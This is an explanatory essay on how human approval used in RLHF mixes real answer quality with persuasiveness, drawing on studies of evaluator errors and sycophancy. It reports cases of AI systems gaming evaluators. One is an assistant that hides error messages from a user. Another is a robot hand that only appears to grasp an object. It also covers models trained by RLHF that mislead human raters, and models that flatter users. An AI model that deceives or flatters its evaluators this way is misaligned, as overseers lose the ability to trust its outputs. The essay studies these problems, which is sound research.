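# Separating real quality from persuasiveness in the human approval that trains AI models

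## What does a quick approval measure?

Human approval is one of the main signals that developers use to train AI models such as ChatGPT. An evaluator rates an answer or picks the better of two, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that evaluators prefer. The method's main advantage is that people can often recognise a good answer even if they could not write one or say in advance what would make it good. But evaluators usually judge quickly, and they approve more of answers that are correct and useful, but also of answers that sound confident, flatter them or hide their faults. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the part of approval that tracks quality from the part that tracks persuasiveness, so that training can use only the first.

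### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written scoring rule.

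*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote sample answers to one set of prompts, then ranked the model's answers to a larger set. Evaluators preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several training stages, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps up to date. Automatic checks supply the reward for much of mathematics and code, and AI models give much of the feedback that people once gave. Leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset, though each costs a dollar or more.

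To turn comparisons into numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and a winning answer need not be a good one. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong. The evaluator still picks the less bad one.

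Nobody observes r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number. For each pair, they adjust the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read, which makes training on human judgement affordable.

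The model in training is called the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards answers with high scores. If it moves too far, the policy starts to produce text that exploits quirks of the reward model, so developers add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of the model it started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

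maximise E[r] − (1/β) · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where E[r] is the average score of the policy's answers and β sets how hard training pushes. The ideal solution is simple. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. There is also a way to use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

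### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use separate symbols for three meanings of "reward". R* is what the developers really want, such as a correct program. R_human is what evaluators say about the answer under ordinary working conditions, typically alone and with limited time. R_train is the score used in training, usually the output of a reward model fitted to R_human.

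Their programming task shows how much the three can differ. R* required a program to pass a full suite of tests, averaging 34 per problem, that people had written without a time limit. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues designed R_train to imitate them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite. R_train correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

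A better reward model can close the gap between R_train and R_human, which matters because a policy can otherwise earn high scores with text that any person would immediately reject. But even a perfect copy of the evaluators' judgements would include their mistakes, so the gap between R_human and R* would remain.

### Quality plus persuasion

A simple way to describe that remaining gap is to write the score behind an approval as a sum:

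r = q + b

Here q is the quality component, the part of the approval that would remain after a careful judgement made with ample time, evidence or expertise. The persuasion component, b, is the part that comes from an answer seeming better than it is.

Suppose a user asks for a short piece of code. One answer is a bare function that works. Another has headings, comments and a confident explanation, but the code fails on some inputs. A third has the same trimmings and works. With invented numbers:

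| Answer | q | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Polished and wrong | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Polished and right | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The polished wrong answer beats the plain right one with probability σ(1.2 − 1) = σ(0.2), or about 55%. If only q counted, the right answer would win 73% of the time. The polished right answer scores higher than both, so training on approval often works well when a model can be both right and polished. It does harm on hard questions, where the polished answers tend to be wrong.

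Optimisation amplifies a 55% preference for the wrong answer. If a starting model produces only the plain right answer and the polished wrong one, each half the time, best-of-4 returns the wrong one 94% of the time. A single wrong draw among the four is enough, because 1.2 ranks above 1 however small the difference. Reinforcement learning with β = 10 raises the wrong answer's share to 88%. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect the direction, since e^(βr) = e^(βq) × e^(βb), and a unit of persuasion counts for as much as a unit of quality. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with real evaluators, where RLHF raised approval with hardly any gain in correctness.

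The sum is a simplification, because polish may well raise approval more for a wrong answer than for a right one whose merits are easy to see, in which case b depends on q. Comparisons also depend only on the total r, so they alone cannot determine how much of r is q.

### Why more data does not help

Evaluators also make ordinary slips, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Under that assumption, the 55% in the example becomes 54.5%, and a 73% preference becomes 71%. Such slips pull every preference towards an even split but do not reverse a ranking, and the random error they add to an estimate shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A measured share of 55% has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and half a point with 10,000.

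Collecting more comparisons does not remove the effect of persuasiveness. When raters prefer a polished wrong answer, ten thousand comparisons establish its higher score more firmly than a hundred would. Shapira and colleagues rule out sampling error by assuming that developers know the exact preference probabilities of the whole population and can fit any reward function. If the fitted reward still favours agreement over correction, the cause must be what people prefer.

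Even a small bias can lead a person to approve the worse of two answers, because the bias only has to exceed the difference in quality between them, which is often small. Lambert lists several forms of human bias, including giving too much weight to an answer's opening, favouring length and formatting, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or sound judgement. He also offers a rule of thumb that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while feedback from AI models has low noise and high bias. This may be right as a comparison between the two sources, but it doesn't make human bias harmless.

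### Persuasion, agreement and concealment

The persuasion component has several sources. One is presentation, which is persuasion in the narrow sense. People who are short of time rely on shortcuts, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which evaluators approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long. Another source is agreement with the evaluator's beliefs, so the same sentence can gain approval from one evaluator and lose it with another. A third is concealment, where an answer gains approval because of what the evaluator doesn't see.

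Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a small example of concealment. An AI assistant runs commands to install graphics drivers on a user's computer. The installation fails in two separate runs, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error messages so that the user will not see them. The evaluator compares the two logs and prefers the one without visible errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an older case, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

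These sources call for different remedies. Extra time helps an evaluator see through a confident tone. It does not help an evaluator who was never shown an error message and needs more information, and it may do little for one who shares the misconception in the answer.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error as the amount by which the return that the evaluator infers from the visible record exceeds the true return, and they speak of "deceptive inflation" when a policy appears to do better than it does. The definition does not refer to what the model wants or believes. The robot hand did not need to intend to fool anyone, because training reinforced whichever movements evaluators preferred. Wen and colleagues likewise call the misleading behaviour in their study "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it.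 The split into q and b applies whether or not a model could intend to mislead.

### What counts as quality

Style can contribute to q as well as b, so the two don't correspond neatly to content and style. Lambert compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One says, in effect, to practise and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the person to pick the one or two points that matter most. The warmth of the second reply is arguably part of the help. Clear structure can likewise make a correct explanation usable, and Lambert argues that style is too closely bound to information to dismiss as decoration.

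No list of features can therefore define q. A warm tone belongs to quality when it helps a nervous speaker and to persuasion when it makes bad financial advice easier to accept. Defining q requires an outside standard, and the two main candidates are careful judgement and ground truth. Careful judgement means checking whether the evaluator would still approve given time, evidence and expertise. Ground truth is a standard of correctness independent of the approval, such as a full test suite or agreement among experts who have no time limit.

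Neither standard is perfect. A test suite doesn't measure whether the code is readable, and experts with ample time may still prefer answers that agree with them. We also have to decide whose careful judgement should count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Any measured value of q depends on the standard used, so flaws in that standard weaken any claim to have separated quality from persuasion.

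### Annotators and users

Approval comes from annotators and from users of a product. Annotators are paid, follow written instructions and often judge answers to someone else's questions. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two versions of a reply, while they are trying to get something done. They know better than any annotator what they wanted, and they have a personal stake in being right.

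Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if evaluators favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They have not tested this. Some developers have paid annotators to hold their own conversations with a model and rate the replies as they go, so if the conjecture is right, those annotators, like users, should favour replies that agree with them.

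An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows what can happen when the two kinds of feedback mix. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes. The clicks were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users usually click seconds after an answer appears, but they may know much more about the quality of its advice after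 following it for a month.

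## What do evaluators miss when they have little time?

Evaluators who work quickly tend to miss faults that they could find only by searching, testing or looking something up. They are better at noticing obvious faults, such as a refusal to answer, and a confident tone makes the less obvious ones harder to see. More time helps with some of this, but many evaluators also lack the evidence or skill to judge an answer well, and people often stop checking before they have to.

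### Quick and careful readers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Crowdworkers first tried the questions under a time limit. After reading a question and its options, they had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five more seconds to answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

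Crowdworkers with no time limit read the whole text and spent most of an hour on each text and its twenty questions. Three of them answered each question in a sample of 367, and their majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer among the question's writer and earlier careful readers.

The gap of 45 percentage points overstates the effect of time alone. A majority of three readers is usually more accurate than a single reader. If the three made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 85% of the time for the majority to reach 93.5%. To get hard questions, Pang and colleagues also paid writers a bonus for each one that careful readers could answer and most hurried readers could not.

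The hurried readers scored 83.8% on check questions that could be answered with a keyword search, such as who spoke a particular line. A short time limit therefore lowers accuracy only a little when people know what to look for, but a great deal when the answer depends on the whole text. Rating a chatbot's summary of a long report in one minute is the harder kind of task.

### Confident wording

Many evaluators have no time limit but earn a fixed sum per task, so careful checking lowers their hourly pay. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of AI-written texts for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia to check facts and mentioned no time limit. The workers earned a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

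The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone through instructions that the crowdworkers could not see. In one version, they told the model to write assertively and persuasively, as if it knew the subject well, and in another, to be cautious and uncertain. They then checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. Excluding refusals, the share of texts with a factual error was as follows.

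| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

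The researchers reviewed at most about sixty texts per tone and knew what the experiment was testing, so the order of their three figures is uncertain. The gap between the two columns is harder to dismiss, because even with an unmodified tone, crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

An evaluator's first impression of an answer also affects how they judge its other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then expected to find other faults in it. The same habit would raise the ratings of an answer that makes a good first impression.

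In an earlier part of the study, a separate group gave overall marks out of five by whatever criteria they liked. Refusals lowered the marks most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. People may care more about accuracy than this suggests. The researchers estimated the effect from errors that other crowdworkers had found, so the estimate would be too low if those workers missed most of them. When people had to look for specific errors before giving an overall mark, their marks followed those errors more closely.

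### Fast approval

Judging substance also takes longer than judging style. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 32 people with degrees in climate-related fields rated chatbot answers to 300 questions about climate change. They worked at their own pace, and could look up a detail but not do extensive research. They rated four aspects of each answer's presentation (style, clarity, language and tone) and four of its substance (accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well it conveyed uncertainty). The raters took longer to judge substance, although accuracy was the quickest of those four aspects.

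High ratings also came faster than low ones, partly because raters who gave one of the two lowest marks had to pick out the fault from a list. But higher marks were still faster among marks of three to five, which didn't require this step. This trend may also explain why accuracy was quick to rate, since in one comparison GPT-4's answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and between 2.7 and 3.3 for the other aspects of substance.

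Fast approval could be harmless, since good answers may need less thought. But finding a fault may also take time, and people may approve an answer when they stop looking without finding one. The timings fit both explanations. The raters also saw AI-written critiques of many answers, and the critiques about substance quoted Wikipedia, so raters probably spent some of the extra time reading them.

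### Convincing wrong answers

An evaluator who does not know the facts may take them from the answer itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false, with no time limit. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool people, basing them on Wikipedia articles, so the researchers knew which were true.

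Sixteen people saw only the claims. The rest also saw relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both, or a pair of GPT-3.5 arguments for and against the claim. The explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time. Average accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But the results differed greatly depending on whether the AI's explanation was right.

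| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

People could give only two verdicts, so an accuracy of 35% means they accepted 65% of the wrong explanations. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right is called the false positive rate. People who saw only the claim reached the wrong verdict 51% of the time on the same items, so seeing the explanation made people less accurate.

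The evaluators spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, which they could do without knowing anything about the subject.

The last row of the table is relevant to any plan to give evaluators more time. These people had the Wikipedia evidence as well as the explanation, and spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, nearly three times as long as people with the explanation alone. They still accepted 57% of the wrong explanations, compared with 65% for the explanation-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Showing people arguments for both sides lowered the figure to 44%, but they then did worse on claims where the AI had been right, because the AI could argue well for either verdict.

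Programmers can test an answer instead of relying on how it reads. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 people, nearly all of them students who studied computing or had programming experience, to assess pairs of answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair and a person wrote the other, and the two appeared in random order with identical formatting. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes per pair. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tested at least one answer.

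The researchers had already identified the wrong answers by comparing the answers with accepted ones and official documentation. The 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. Seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

Participants preferred the human answer about 65% of the time, so they were not generally taken in by ChatGPT. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time, but this is less striking given that ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. All these percentages are rough because there were so few participants.

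Both studies used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long overtaken, so they are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot is wrong but more useful as evidence of what people do when it is. In a more recent experiment on reporting illegal online content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people were again less accurate when the AI assisting them made a mistake. Near misses reduced accuracy more than suggestions that were entirely out of scope. Accuracy fell less with an "evaluative" format, which sets out evidence for and against an option instead of recommending one. But that format also made people slower when the AI was right, a drawback similar to the one that Si and colleagues found with two-sided arguments.

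People can rate a misleading conversation more highly than an accurate one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. Across several frontier models, both kinds of argument could change people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, so they could recognise the problem once they had the missing information, but a rating at the end of the first conversation would have come before that.

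### Varying the time limit

A study with a single time limit, or none, cannot show how errors fall as evaluators get more time. Comparing fast workers with slow ones does not show this either, because they may differ in other ways. Si and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between time and accuracy (0.10). Among people who saw only the AI explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so slower judgements tended to be less accurate. Perhaps people spent longer on the claims that confused them.

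In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones at their own pace. They averaged seven seconds per picture and were right only 54% of the time. Quick decisions were close to chance, and accuracy rose with viewing time. Because people chose how long to look, either looking longer improved their judgement or better judges looked longer. Randomly assigning viewing times would help separate these explanations.

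*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by randomly varying how long each picture stayed on the screen. People recognised AI-generated images 72% of the time after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty, so half of the improvement came from the first four extra seconds. Some images remained convincing however long people looked. The share of generated images that most viewers misjudged fell from 43% after one second to 17% after twenty, and was still 17% with unlimited time.

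Time pressure also changes how people use advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles with or without time pressure. The participants played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens, using written rules that determined the right choice. Some saw an AI recommendation before deciding, some saw it only after making a first choice, and others had no help or a mixture. Under time pressure, people relied too heavily on the AI's advice when they saw it first, more so than with the other arrangements. That difference did not appear among people who had no time pressure. An evaluator reading a finished answer is in a similar position to the people who saw the recommendation first, because both see an answer before they have thought about the question.

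In another experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People changed their behaviour when the timer first appeared and largely kept their new habits after it was gone. If annotators do the same, occasionally lifting their time limit may not produce careful judgements, and developers might do better to recruit separate people for careful work.

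Few experiments seem to randomise the time limit, and neither the image study nor the alien puzzles involved rating a chatbot's answers. Apparently no equivalent of the image curve shows how the false positive rate for such ratings changes from thirty seconds to five minutes to an hour. Without one, developers cannot say how much accuracy they would gain by paying for longer judgements.

### What more minutes would cure

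Lack of time is the main problem when the evidence is available and the evaluator can understand it. The hurried readers in Pang and colleagues' test had the right text on their screens and mostly needed to read it. But a small extension may help very little. In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used passages from the same collection and tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. They introduced the longer limits in later rounds, so practice may have affected the comparison, but a more basic explanation is that nobody can read a 5,000-word story in two minutes. For this kind of task, the limit may need to rise from one minute to thirty to make a useful difference.

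People also have to use the time they get. In the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a passage to choose between a right and a wrong answer. They paid 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct choice to discourage guessing. Even so, the median worker with only the passage finished in 69 seconds. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. A higher limit makes little difference to people who already stop early, so developers may also need to change the payment or the instructions.

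Parrish and colleagues also changed the evidence while keeping the time limit fixed. Writers who had read the whole story argued for each answer, right and wrong, and picked short extracts to support it. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, crowdworkers were right 68% of the time with the passage alone. Extracts, which showed them where to look, raised this to 73%. Adding the arguments gave 72%, so telling people what to conclude did not help further.

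How the writers presented the evidence still affected people's choices. In the version with arguments, each additional extract made people about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Each additional ten words of argument added about one point, even though arguments for right answers weren't longer than arguments for wrong ones.

More time can make up for missing evidence if evaluators are able to look for it. Kabir and colleagues' programmers could use extra minutes to search and run tests, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study could have checked more facts. But people who saw only an AI explanation of a claim had no source in the experiment to compare it with, so they could do little more than reread it. More time also wouldn't reveal the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example.

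Skill is harder to separate from time because a skilled person gets more out of each minute. The hurried readers in Pang and colleagues' test improved with practice from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last under the same time limit, probably because they learned better ways to search.

Raters with formal knowledge of a subject can miss faults too. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers, each with one deliberate fault, and showed them to climate-educated raters without AI help. At least one of three raters found 83% of the faults, but a majority found only 60% and all three found 33%, which implies that the average rater missed about four in ten. Since different raters missed different faults, a second or third rater may catch some that the first would miss even with ten more minutes. Showing raters an AI critique raised the share found by a majority to 77%.

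Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking a wrong answer, although half of their participants blamed a lack of expertise. Their sample of twelve people is too small to show that expertise doesn't matter. In programming, expertise probably affects which tests people think of. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote only a few simple tests per program and could have written more with extra time. But more tests won't reveal a bug that only an empty list triggers if the evaluator never thinks of trying one.

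## How much does approval reward agreement and flattery?

People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, but the effect is modest in most data. Researchers checked three large collections of human comparisons for pairs in which one answer agreed with the user more than the other. Evaluators chose the answer that agreed more about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is deserved, because the user was right in many of these cases. It is harder to tell how much approval an answer gains by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

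### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early estimate. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were alike. A regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

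P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap between the two hidden scores written as a weighted sum of features. Each weight measures how much a feature affects the choice when the other 22 are equal. The weight on agreement should therefore exclude any approval that agreeable answers get because they are also more truthful or better written.

Single features changed a response's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised approval. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. This suggests the list leaves out little that a reward model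 could have used.

The regression cannot show that the preference for agreement is a bias. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a good answer should respect some of these but perhaps not others. If a vegetarian asks for a recipe without meat, for example, a good answer matches that preference. The control for truthfulness is also imperfect, because it relied on GPT-4's judgment. When a user is right, the agreeable answer is usually the truthful one, so if GPT-4 missed a difference in truthfulness, the regression could have attributed a preference for truth to agreement.

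Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the error and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

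These crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's mistake, so the test does not measure how much people reward agreement with their own beliefs. It does show that a well-written falsehood can persuade a third party, though the researchers had made the falsehoods unusually convincing by keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts.

### When the user is wrong

A more direct approach is to sort comparisons by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with an AI grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The grader labelled each claim in a user's message, for example as valid, invalid or contested, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human labels on whether agreement was inappropriate in about 92% of nearly 400 test cases.

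The researchers applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two models' answers and vote on them. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

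| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The second row shows that evaluators favoured agreement with true claims, as a careful judge would, so the top row does not necessarily show a general taste for flattery. The bottom row comes closest to isolating the persuasion component, and the collections differ widely on it. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly penalised agreement with a mistaken moral claim, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena rewarded it more than they rewarded agreement with a true fact.

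This difference fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they judge replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters do this, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were instructed to choose as if they had written the requests. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. But the collections also differ in topics, models and instructions, any of which could explain the pattern.

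Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not control for other qualities of the answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Sharma and colleagues controlled for them but did not sort the claims by validity. An analysis that did both would better estimate how much unwarranted agreement increases approval.

Counting how often answers agree with the user may also miss some of the sycophancy a model learns from the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became sycophantic after training on pairs in which the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). The effect seemed to come from weak signals in many pairs, none of which was obviously sycophantic.

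### Flattery in personal advice

Many requests for advice have no correct answer, so researchers need another standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, with replies from Reddit users and professional columnists
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had answered with yes
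- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature

The article's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Press accounts differ on whether this means 49% or 49 percentage points, but the results for advice requests show that it means percentage points. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of replies that took a clear position, and a 49% increase on that would be 58%. The models averaged 87%, based on the counts in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points.

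The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 for the three sets, so it is also in percentage points. Only the 48 is an ordinary comparison with people. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes, where the human rate is zero because the researchers chose posts on which the community had blamed the poster. The 47% is just the rate at which the models endorsed the harmful actions.

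The 48-point gap also depends on leaving out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly opposed the user's action, which made up 68% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model. With all replies included, the preprint's counts imply that models endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people 12%. Models explicitly opposed it only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. So models differed from people at least as much in how rarely they objected as in how often they endorsed the action.

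Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to such replies in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

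Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the endorsing model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chats, the endorsed group rated quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, the reported margin of error implies that a random person from that group would give the chatbot a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time.

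People who were endorsed in the live chats also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the endorsing chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as they did the disapproving one (7% and 8%), so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises other experiments in which people also trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An evaluator who mistakes agreement for objectivity will reward it sincerely, so telling evaluators to be honest may not help.

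### Warranted agreement and wanted warmth

These ratings do not establish that people are biased towards flattery, because the live chats compared endorsement with condemnation. The instructions for the second chatbot described the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had also chosen conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to give low marks to a chatbot that kept telling them they were wrong.

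The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of bias, because the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants still rated the endorsing reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Calling this bias assumes that the community was right, and its members may be harsher than other people. Neither experiment included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison would be hard to construct.

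One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone independently of its verdict. Half of the participants read a friendly, human-like version and half read a more machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, so the extra approval for endorsing replies must have come from the verdict.

Other measures combine the two. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ELEPHANT, which counts how often a reply offers emotional validation, uses indirect language or accepts the user's framing of a problem. When asked for advice, models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies and people did so in 22%. In the preference data the researchers examined, the chosen answers contained more validation and indirect language than the rejected ones but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Evaluators may have been rewarding kindness,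 which a person in distress could still value after careful thought.

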